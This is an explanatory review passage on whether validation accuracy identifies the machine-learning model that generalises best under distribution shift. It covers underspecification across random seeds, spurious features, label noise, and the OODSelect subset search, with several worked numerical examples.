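Suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.3 per day. An infection that lasts one day (D = 1) with a transmission rate β of 1.3 would produce this growth, and so would one that lasts 20 days (D = 20) with β = 0.35. In this model, the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD), which is about 3% in the first case and 58% in the second. If a forecaster sets aside some of the early case counts as validation data, the two versions will predict them equally well. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the forecast depended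 on the starting value of D used in the fitting procedure.

Underspecification is different from a real conflict between ID accuracy and performance in use. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate such a conflict with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors drew around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the most accurate model on that data has to use the ink. That model will do badly on photographs taken before any doctor has judged the lesion. Every training run should learn to rely on the ink, and the models that do will score higher in validation.

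When a procedure is underspecified, a model that generalises well can have the same validation score as one that does not, and identical training runs can fail in different ways. A developer can then add a further requirement without losing in-distribution accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this in a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Copies trained with different seeds or types of network unit differed in how much they relied on the time of day and on which laboratory tests doctors had ordered. Those patterns partly reflect hospital routine and may differ between hospitals. When the researchers retrained the model without the time information, it did just as well on in-distribution data.

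### Retraining image classifiers

To test for underspecification in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times with small changes, usually only to the seed, and compared the results on stress tests. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions to ImageNet pictures, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy and its standard deviation across copies, with each corruption at full strength:

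| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The table supports standard validation for choosing between models, since BiT has the higher ImageNet score and does better on every other test. Choosing among copies of the same model is harder. ResNet-50's standard deviation was 24 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones (0.024 against 0.001, with accuracy as a proportion). If the scores are roughly normal and unrelated to validation, the best of 50 copies will be about 5 percentage points better on pixelated images than the copy a developer picks by validation score. On ObjectNet, the expected gap is only about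 half a point.

For both models, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on each corruption all included zero. The data rule out a strong correlation but are consistent with a modest one. With 50 models, an estimate of exactly zero has an interval from about −0.28 to 0.28, and with 30 models the interval is wider.

Accuracy on ObjectNet was somewhat correlated with accuracy on ImageNet images of the same classes. Spearman's correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (interval 0.13 to 0.71). For BiT, whose interval excludes zero, the validation score was a weak guide to accuracy on ObjectNet.

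The researchers also checked whether the copies differed by more than chance. If errors had fallen at random among the ResNet-50 copies, a spread in accuracy as large as the observed one would have occurred about 20% of the time on the ordinary images and 0.2% of the time on ObjectNet. This agrees with Jordan's finding that differences between seeds are mostly noise on in-distribution data but real on shifted data.

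### Medical models

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in a medical system. They fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the seed, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. There were fewer pictures from the new camera, but that is unlikely to explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007).

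On the four familiar cameras, two of the copies were also nearly equal in how well their stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease, but on the new camera they clearly differed. A clinic with the new camera would therefore get different risk estimates from two models that looked alike in testing. Ten copies are too few to estimate a correlation with any precision, so this case shows that hidden differences exist but not whether validation scores could have predicted them. In a similar test of a skin-disease classifier, most of the extra variation between skin types was small enough to be sampling noise.

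The evidence is firmer for linear models, which are much simpler. Geneticists use them to predict traits such as eye pressure by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so a model can use any one variant from a group with almost no change in ID accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that chose different variants from each group, using data from mostly British people. The models' performance on other British people had a correlation of only 0.135 with their performance on people from other backgrounds. With so many models, the interval is narrow, from 0.07 to 0.20, so the correlation exists but is much too weak to help in choosing a model.

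If two seeds of one model can produce significantly different scores, a significant difference between single runs of two models may also be due to the seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes this point about medical imaging. It cites an earlier estimate that 86% of classification papers in the field had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming to beat a rival method. That estimate did not include variation between seeds. Simulations that include it show that researchers need more evidence before claiming that one model is better.

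### BERT with different pretraining seeds

McCoy and colleagues had kept BERT's pretrained weights fixed. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI. The resulting 100 models all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched half of MNLI. The table shows how closely their ranking there agreed with their ranking on other tests:

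| Test | Spearman's correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Word overlap | 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.28 |
| MNLI, mismatched half | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.31 |
| Negation | 0.17 | −0.04 to 0.36 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.38 |
| Length mismatch | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.50 |
| Spelling errors | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.56 |

The HANS figure is the correlation that McCoy and colleagues' study left open, though it comes from a larger version of BERT. It is low enough to support the view that picking a seed by its MNLI score is almost the same as picking one at random for performance on HANS. The correlations for length mismatch and spelling errors are high enough that picking by MNLI score is somewhat better than chance for those tests. Scores on many of the tests also differed widely between the five pretrained versions, so fine-tuning seeds are not the only source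 of variation.

The most revealing row is the one for the mismatched half of MNLI, which has the same task in different genres. When Williams and colleagues compared three architectures on the two halves, the scores were almost identical. Yet among these 100 models the correlation was only 0.11. When candidates are within a point of each other, the validation score may therefore fail to rank them even on very similar data. So the low figure for HANS is weak evidence that HANS and MNLI measure unrelated abilities.

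### Perfect validation scores

Models with different designs can also get the same validation score if the validation set is too easy to separate them. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, studied tests of whether a model can recombine what it has learned. In COGS, the model turns an English sentence into a logical formula. Its validation set resembles the training data, while a separate generalisation set has new combinations of familiar words and structures. In SCAN, the model turns instructions such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in the version they used, the test sequences are longer than those in training.

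The researchers varied small details of the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Some variants changed the relative size of the numbers that represent words and the numbers that represent positions in the sentence. Others encoded the distance between words instead of their absolute positions, or reused the same weights in every layer. These are averages over five seeds:

| Dataset | Variant | Validation | Generalisation |
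|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | Word numbers scaled up | 100% | 78% |
| COGS | No scaling | 100% | 62% |
| COGS | Position numbers scaled down | 100% | 80% |
| SCAN | Standard Transformer | 100% | 30% |
| SCAN | Shared layers | 100% | 21% |
| SCAN | Distances between words | 100% | 72% |
| SCAN | Distances and shared layers | 100% | 100% |

A developer with only the validation scores on SCAN would have no reason to prefer the model that generalises perfectly to the one that gets 21%. Most of these differences in generalisation are larger than the variation between seeds, so they reflect the design more than luck. Data that tested generalisation could have revealed them.

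A saturated validation score also makes early stopping risky. Kim and Linzen, who introduced COGS, reported a generalisation accuracy of 35% for a Transformer. Csordás and colleagues later measured generalisation to new combinations every 500 steps and marked where the original stopping rule, which allows five checks without improvement, would have ended training. In some cases the model had less than half of its final generalisation accuracy at that point, although its validation score had little room left to improve.

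Csordás and colleagues instead trained for a fixed 50,000 steps, and their best model reached 81%, 46 points above the earlier 35%. When they turned off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's original code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 65%, a gain of 30 points. The remaining 16 points came with changes to the scaling, the learning rate and label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less certain answers.

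The split between 30 and 16 is only approximate, because the original set-up was very unstable. Changing its seed from 1 to 2 lowered the accuracy to 2.5%. COGS has no validation set for generalisation, so Csordás and colleagues had to look at the generalisation test set to find out what worked. The 81% may therefore be slightly too high, but that could hardly explain a gain of 46 points. They conclude that datasets of this kind should come with a validation set for generalisation as well as an ordinary one, and that developers should use accuracy on the generalisation validation set, not loss, to decide when to stop training.

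### Newer experiments with small models

The main results supporting this position come from models of 2019 to 2021, such as BERT-large (340 million parameters). Researchers have since reproduced the pattern in small models trained on artificial tasks, where they can see which rule each model has learned.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted all the training data. The first requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the second also requires proper nesting, so ")(" is invalid. All the models scored at least 99% on in-distribution validation data. On strings where the rules give different answers, most of the models fell into two groups, one following each rule.

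A smaller group of models judged OOD strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have been using that shortcut on ID data, where it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid strings, so their validation scores gave no sign of it. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and other settings.

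*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes a similar choice between rules in English grammar. To turn "The dog has eaten" into a question, a model can move the first auxiliary verb to the front or move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules give "Has the dog eaten?", but only the main-clause rule gives a correct question for "The dog that can swim has eaten". A model that follows either rule scores 100% on in-distribution data in which the rules always agree. On sentences where they disagree, it scores 100% if it follows the main-clause rule and 0% if it follows the other. Outcomes were inconsistent across random seeds when the training data encouraged competing rules.

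In both experiments, the researchers removed every training example on which the rules would give different answers. Natural datasets usually contain some such examples, as MNLI does for the word-overlap shortcut, so the experiments show how such a tie can arise but not how common it is.

Ties of this kind may also become less common as models grow. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained Transformers with hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not, so the average over seeds described individual models poorly. One-layer models failed on the longer numbers despite perfect in-distribution accuracy. Among larger models, the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually with size until most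 did.

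## The case that validation can favour the wrong model

Validation scores give a developer little help when candidates score nearly the same, and some researchers make the stronger claim that the model with the higher score can generalise worse. The usual explanation is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings. Because the validation set comes from the same source as the training data, the feature predicts the label there too, and a model that relies on it gets a higher score.

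### A worked case

An example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, telling cows from camels, shows how validation can favour the wrong model. If the cows in the training photographs usually stand on grass and the camels on sand, a model can learn to judge by the background instead of the animal. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of the training and validation photographs, but in only 10% of those from the place where the developer will use the model. Suppose also that a model that judges by shape is right 80% of the time on both sets of photographs.

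The developer keeps the background model, because it scores 90% on the validation set and the shape model scores 80%. In the new place the background model scores 10% and the shape model still scores 80%, so the selection regret is 70 points. Other models might judge some photographs, picked at random, by the background and the rest by shape:

| Share judged by background | Validation accuracy | Accuracy in the new place |
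|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 85% | 45% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 27.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% |

Each point gained on validation costs seven points in the new place, and Spearman's correlation is −1.

More data from the same source would not help, and a larger validation set would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. If background and shape mislead independently, they disagree on 26 of every 100 validation photographs, and the background is right on 18 of those 26. The best rule for the validation data is therefore to trust the background whenever the two disagree, which is what the background model does.

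The same mistake can happen even if the background remains a fairly good clue. The background model's accuracy equals the share of photographs in which the background matches the animal, so it is less accurate than the shape model whenever that share is below 80%. If the share falls only from 90% to 85%, the model with the higher validation score is still the better one.

An average score can also hide the problem. If a tenth of the new photographs have the reversed backgrounds and the rest are like the training data, the background model scores 82% overall and beats the shape model, although it scores only 10% on that tenth.

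Researchers have built such reversals into data. In ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they add colours correlated with the labels. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the baseline methods were accurate on two versions of the data in which the colour pointed to the right label, and did poorly on a third in which it pointed to the wrong one. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a similar result with an extreme artificial correlation. Models trained in the standard way relied on it completely and did worse than chance once the researchers flipped it. These experiments confirm that models will rely on misleading correlations, but they do not show that real data contain them.

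### Falling trends on Camelyon17

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for reversals in data that researchers already used, and reported the results in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They began with Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task on which Miller and colleagues had found models with similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy.

They took ten copies of an image classifier that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. In each copy they froze every layer except the last, which they retrained from scratch with ten seeds and for one to ten epochs. This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models. The retraining seed made little difference, but the number of epochs mattered. For nearly all ten copies, among models built on the same copy, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

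The ID accuracies of these models were very close together, so Teney and colleagues also used a method that forces models to differ. It trains 24 final layers at once and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = classification loss + λ Σₓ Σᵢ<ⱼ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

Here h stands for the features that the frozen network computes from a training image x, and gᵢ(h) is the highest output of the i-th layer. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) measures how sensitive that output is to each feature. The product of two gradients is large when two layers depend on the same features, so the penalty pushes the layers to use different ones. The weight λ, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty.

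The resulting 24,000 models covered a much wider range, which made the pattern clear. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy kept rising. A developer who kept the model with the highest ID accuracy would therefore not choose the one that works best at the new hospital. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns partly because of how they sampled their models.

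The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary practice. Its clearest evidence comes from models trained to be unusual, and only in their last layer. This evidence shows that models with lower ID accuracy can generalise better, but not that a developer would have such a model among the candidates. The falling trends among the ordinary models are more relevant, but they cover a narrow range, and the paper presents them as scatter plots without correlation coefficients. Teney and colleagues also point out that the best methods for Camelyon17, which use extra knowledge about the task, score higher than any model in their experiment on both ID and OOD accuracy. The trade-off therefore results from this way of training, and better methods can avoid it.

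### Five further datasets

For five other datasets, Teney and colleagues used only well-known training methods, such as rebalancing the classes or blending pairs of training examples. They repeated every experiment with ten seeds and scored the model after each epoch.

| Dataset | Task | OOD score | Relation between ID and OOD scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime, research papers | Sort abstracts into 172 categories | Accuracy in another time period | Clear trade-off |
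| Waterbirds | Tell two classes of bird apart on two kinds of background | Worst-group accuracy | Inverse |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy | Trade-off after full fine-tuning, almost none when only the last layer was trained |
| WildTime, yearbook portraits | Classify people as male or female | Accuracy in another time period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
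| WildTime, hospital records | Predict whether a patient will soon be readmitted | Accuracy in another time period | Mostly positive |

Teney and colleagues count the first four as inverse patterns "to different extent", and the differences are large. On the research papers and Waterbirds, ID and OOD accuracy clearly peaked at different epochs, and the training methods that did well on one measure did less well on the other. They conclude that ID validation is unsuitable for both early stopping and model selection on those two datasets. On the yearbook portraits, a developer who trusted validation would avoid all the bad models and choose one only slightly worse than the best.

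Even if the two accuracies rose and fell together, noise would often make them peak at slightly different epochs. The wide gap between the peaks on the research papers and Waterbirds is therefore stronger evidence than the small gaps on the portraits.

Teney and colleagues chose the five datasets without knowing what patterns they would find, so they did not select cases to produce the "four out of five" result. However, this figure is not an estimate of how common reversals are, since all five datasets come from research on OOD generalisation, where people collect datasets because models struggle with them. They say the frequency is difficult to estimate.

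They also found inverse patterns that other researchers had not pointed out in their own published results. One study found the pattern on three NLI benchmarks whose test sets differed severely from the training data, but found a positive correlation in question answering, where the shift was milder. This agrees with the worked case, in which a small drop in the background's reliability left the order of the models unchanged.

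### The linear theory

Teney and colleagues prove that a trade-off can arise even in linear regression. In their model, the label depends on invariant features, whose relation to it is the same everywhere:

y = γ · x_inv + ε

The spurious features depend on the label, with an amount of noise that changes from one setting to another. Each has the form

z = y + αe,

where e is random noise and α is its size in the setting concerned. Adding such a feature to the regression always lowers the expected ID error. The theorem states that it raises the OOD error if α changes enough between the two settings.

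A small example shows how much is enough. Let there be one invariant feature x, with y = x + ε, and let ε and e be independent with variance 1. A model that uses only x has a mean squared error of 1 in both settings. Now add z, with α = 0.5 in the training data. The regression learns to predict

x + b(z − x), with b = 1/(1 + α²) = 0.8,

and its ID error falls from 1 to 0.2. If the noise in the new setting has size α′, the error there is (1 − b)² + b²α′², or 0.04 + 0.64α′². With α′ = 1 this is 0.68, so z still helps. With α′ = 2 it is 2.6, much worse than without z. The change happens at an α′ of about 1.22.

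In this example, z rises with y in the new setting too, but it is noisier there, and the model still gives it the weight that suited the training data.

Teney and colleagues call this condition misspecification, to distinguish it from the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues describe. Under misspecification, the training objective favours models that generalise badly, as it did with the skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks. More data collected in the same way will not remove the bias, because the extra examples have it too.

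### Noisy labels

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues study networks that fit such labels perfectly. The real signal in an image cannot explain a wrong label, so the network has to memorise the example from irrelevant details. Those details barely affect its answers on ID data, but can lead it to wrong answers when they change.

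The researchers tested this on satellite images from FMoW. They used five labels and arranged the training set so that 90% of the images came from a region paired with their label, which made region a spurious feature. They then corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 models, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and regularisation. The OOD test consisted of images from later years. They compared three conditions:

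| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The models with an imperfect fit had stopped training early, had stronger regularisation or were narrower. Label noise therefore reversed the trend only when the models had memorised it. On a version of ColoredMNIST, the trend was also positive with little label noise and negative with more. Another experiment indicated that the reversal on these datasets also required the spurious correlation.

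Sanyal and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations are not enough to reverse the trend without label noise. This can hardly be a general rule, since Teney and colleagues found trade-offs without adding any noise, and the worked case has no label noise. A spurious feature improves the validation score only if it adds information that the other features lack. It does so in the worked case because shape predicts the wrong label a fifth of the time.

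The theory for linear classifiers explains why memorising many details is dangerous. Let k be the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, let σ be the spread of the shift, and let C be the highest score that the classifier gives to any example it labels positive. If C is no greater than τγk, the probability that the shift reverses a positive answer is at least

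1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

With τ, M and σ all equal to 1, γ = 0.25 and C = 5, this lower bound is 3% for 25 irrelevant features, 86% for 100 and 99% for 200. The bound rises because the small effects of the individual features add up.

In simulations with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger training sets raised ID accuracy whether or not the labels were noisy. When the labels were noisy, larger sets also lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier used more of the irrelevant features to memorise the additional wrong labels.

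These simulations, however, use a harsh shift that moves each irrelevant feature in the direction that hurts the trained classifier. Miller and colleagues' proof that accuracies lie on a rising line assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the classifier. When Sanyal and colleagues turned the shift away from the worst direction, the negative correlation weakened and gradually became positive. The FMoW result avoids this weakness because its test images are real, but its label noise rate of one half is very high.

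### Whether benchmarks test for spurious features

If spurious features can reverse the ranking of models, we need to explain why, on many datasets, models with higher validation accuracy are also more accurate on shifted data. One possible explanation is that harmful spurious features are rare. Another, which Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, is that most benchmarks do not contain the kind of shift that would expose these features.

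They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, gives a simple version of one condition, which is that the spurious correlation must either reverse in the OOD data or become weak enough compared with the noise. The examples above include both cases, since the background's relation to the animal reversed and the feature z became noisier.

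When the researchers checked leading OOD datasets, most still showed accuracy on the line. They conclude that these datasets are poor tests of robustness to spurious correlations. This would also explain why standard training often achieves the highest OOD accuracy on popular benchmarks, ahead of methods designed to ignore spurious features, since ignoring a feature doesn't improve accuracy if it still predicts the label in the test data. For future benchmarks, the researchers suggest looking for events that change the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

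This argument weakens the case for standard validation without refuting it. A straight line on a benchmark is evidence about the shift in that benchmark, but not evidence that the models would keep their order if a spurious correlation reversed. Many of these shifts are real ones, between years, cameras or hospitals, and if most new settings resemble them, choosing by validation score will usually work. Showing that benchmarks lack harmful shifts does not show how often such shifts occur in use. Researchers also cannot dismiss every dataset with a rising line as a bad test, because then no dataset could count as evidence that validation works.

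### OODSelect

Existing benchmarks could also contain harmful spurious features that are hidden by the average, as in the worked example where a tenth of the photographs had reversed backgrounds. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method, OODSelect, to search for subsets hidden in this way.

They first train thousands of models on the ID data and record which OOD examples each model gets right. They then look for a subset of a given size S on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

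corr(Φ⁻¹(Xs/S), Φ⁻¹(a)).

In this formula, s is the list of weights, a is the list of the models' ID accuracies, and Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. X is a table with a 1 wherever a model is right about an example and a 0 wherever it is wrong, so Xs/S is each model's accuracy on the selected examples. A penalty keeps the total weight close to S.

Any such search will fit the models it uses, so the researchers split the models at random. They used 60% to select the examples and 20% to choose the search settings. They measured the reported correlations on the remaining 20%, which played no part in the selection.

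The most striking result comes from models trained to detect abnormal findings in chest X-rays. The training images came from four collections, and the OOD data were 71,433 images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across all these OOD images, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the total. These figures come from the paper's main illustration. Its full table of results gives 0.85 and a weaker −0.46 for the same sizes, and Spearman's correlation on the subset is only −0.32. All three correlations for the subset are negative, but the ranking of models is only moderately reversed. On smaller subsets the reversal is almost complete, with a correlation of −0.99 for 10,000 images.

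### Whether a search will always find a contrary subset

An obvious objection is that anyone who searches long enough can find a contrary subset. Even a much better model gets some examples wrong that a weaker one gets right, so collecting those examples is bound to produce a negative correlation. The researchers therefore compared their subsets with random subsets of the same size and with the examples that models most often got wrong. The table shows, for each dataset, the largest subset they list with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the threshold they recommend:

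| OOD data | Share of examples | Selected | Random | Most misclassified | Selected (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 47% | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 30% | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
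| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 25% | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 6% | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The random subsets rule out the use of fewer examples alone as the cause of the reversed trend. They leave the objection unanswered because they were not chosen by a search.

For the most part, OODSelect has not simply found hard or mislabelled examples, since subsets made up of the most misclassified examples usually have correlations near zero or above. One exception is the X-rays, where the 7,500 most misclassified images have a correlation of −0.44. Difficulty or wrong labels may therefore account for part of the reversal in X-ray subsets of about that size. Wrong labels would produce a negative correlation because a better model disagrees with them more often.

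The negative correlation held on models the search had never used. This is the best answer to the objection, because the correlation should have disappeared on those models if the search had only exploited accidental errors. It held even when the researchers kept whole families of architectures apart, although its strength changed. Better models therefore share a tendency to fail on these examples. The search also does not always succeed on a large scale, as the 6% for PACS shows.

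Two of the results are weaker because Spearman's correlation is positive for PACS and hospital 5. This suggests that a few models with extreme scores produced the negative values there. A developer who chose by validation score would still do better than chance on those two subsets.

A subset that favours the weaker model can be large even if that model does better on few of its images. For example, two models might be tested on 100 images, with both right on 70, only the stronger one right on another 20, and only the weaker one right on the last 10. The stronger model wins overall by 90 to 80. But on a subset made up of the 70 shared images, the weaker model's 10 and nine of the stronger model's 20, the weaker model wins by 80 to 79, although it does better on only 10 of the 89 images. Similarly, a subset with three quarters of the X-rays can contain many images on which all the models do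 equally well.

MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst one for 6–75% of the new data, but the correlations do not establish this. A moderate negative correlation does not mean that the top model ranks last, and even a strong one does not show how many points a developer would lose by choosing it.

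Salaudeen and colleagues claim more cautiously in the abstract of the conference version that accuracy on the line "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of example. A subset matters most when it corresponds to people or conditions that a user can recognise. The researchers found some evidence of such a correspondence in a subset of 5,000 X-rays, which differed significantly from the whole collection in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. They also tried to describe the subsets of photographs and sketches with language models, but the results were inconsistent.

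MIT EECS also reports that X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity. A hospital that treats many such patients could therefore be worse off with the model that has the highest validation score.

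## Why studies of the correlation disagree

Published correlations between ID and OOD scores run from almost 1 to well below zero. Some of this variation is real, since some shifts preserve the order of the models and others do not. The rest comes from the design of the studies, including which models the researchers compare, how long they train them and how noisy the test scores are.

### How far apart the candidates are

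A simple model shows how much the choice of candidates matters. Suppose that each trained model has an OOD score equal to its ID score plus a difference D of its own:

OOD = ID + D

Here D is independent of the ID score and has a standard deviation of 2 points. Let s be the standard deviation of the ID scores among the models in the comparison. Because ID and D are independent, their variances add, so the OOD scores have a variance of s² + 4. The covariance between the two scores is s², since D adds nothing to it. The correlation is therefore

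s²/(s√(s² + 4)) = s/√(s² + 4).

If the ID scores have a spread of 10 points, as they might among old and new architectures, the correlation is 10/√104, or 0.98. If the spread is 0.2 points, as it might be among seeds of one model, the correlation is 0.2/√4.04, or 0.10. The shift is the same in both cases, and a model that scores one point higher on ID data scores, on average, one point higher on OOD data.

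The effect on selection can be calculated if ID and D are also assumed to be normally distributed. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With s = 0.2, the OOD scores have a standard deviation of 2.01, so the seed with the highest OOD score is expected to be 3.1 points above the mean. If a developer instead picks the seed with the highest ID score, its expected gain on ID data is 1.54 × 0.2 = 0.3 points. Because D is independent of the ID score, the expected gain on OOD data is also 0.3 points, and the expected selection regret is the difference, 2.8 points.

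The same calculation for other spreads gives these results, in points above the average of the ten candidates:

| Spread of ID scores | Correlation | Gain from choosing by validation | Gain available | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 15.4 | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

A researcher who compares architectures and one who compares random seeds could report opposite results about the same distribution shift, and both would be right about the models they compared.

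Several of the model's assumptions can fail. It gives D the same spread in every comparison, although two architectures may well differ more in D than two seeds do. A spread of 2 points is about right for ResNet-50 on heavily pixelated images but ten times too large for the same network on ObjectNet. The model also treats ID scores as exact, although real validation scores contain sampling error. Most importantly, D may not be independent of the ID score. If a spurious feature raises the ID score and lowers D by more, the correlation is negative whatever range is chosen.

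The ID test set can also narrow the range of ID scores. The first version of iWildCam, the wildlife dataset, randomly split each training camera's photographs between the training set and the ID test set. These cameras take pictures in bursts, so many test images showed the same animal in the same place as a training image. When Miller and colleagues plotted fine-tuned models on this version, the points formed a nearly vertical line, with high ID scores and widely varying OOD scores. A later version split the photographs by date but still measured OOD performance on new cameras, and the correlation was much stronger. Miller and colleagues had also changed some training settings, but they are confident that the new split was the main cause.

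### Patterns across 172 pairs of datasets

Even with one method of choosing models, the result varies a lot between datasets. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine pretrained architectures. They compared ID and OOD accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets, which they grouped into ten tasks, and found four patterns:

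| Pattern | Meaning | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy | Almost all pairs in OfficeHome and DomainNet (photographs and drawings of objects), FMoW, iWildCam, RXRX1 (microscope images of cells), some pairs in PACS and VLCS |
| Vertical line | ID accuracy is almost equal, OOD accuracy varies | Almost all pairs in SVIRO (images of the back seats of cars), Camelyon17, the other pairs in PACS and VLCS |
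| Horizontal line | ID accuracy varies, OOD accuracy is always very low | Some pairs in Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) |
| Cloud | No clear relation | The other pairs in Terra Incognita |

The study never found that OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose, and it concludes that maximising ID accuracy is still a good strategy for improving OOD accuracy. The rank correlation between ID and OOD error, averaged over the tasks, was about 0.49. This is far weaker than the near-perfect fits on rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but high enough to be useful.

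Wenzel and colleagues computed a separate correlation for each pair of datasets before averaging, because pooling the raw scores would have been misleading. Models do badly on both tests of a hard pair and well on both tests of an easy one, so the points from the two pairs seem to form a rising line when plotted together, even if ID accuracy predicts nothing within either pair.

The vertical lines could mean that the ID data are so easy that good and bad networks score about the same. On SVIRO, the nine architectures had average ID accuracies between 95% and 99%, but OOD accuracies between 73% and 78%. Wenzel and colleagues doubt this explanation. If it were right, they argue, the same networks should have the best OOD accuracy on every dataset, but the ranking seemed largely random. The ranking would also look random if the OOD differences came mostly from the random seed. Wenzel and colleagues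 trained each configuration only once, to save computing time, so their results cannot be used to tell whether a configuration was better or just had a luckier run.

Averaging each architecture's results over all the tasks makes the relation look much closer. DeiT has the lowest average error on both ID and OOD data (10.1% and 36.4%), and DenseNet has the highest on both (14.5% and 44.3%). The seven architectures in between are also in the same order on both measures, apart from ties. In the simple model above, averaging makes D smaller, because an architecture that does unexpectedly well on one dataset may do unexpectedly badly on another. ID accuracy is therefore a better guide for choosing an architecture for many uses than for choosing a model for one hospital.

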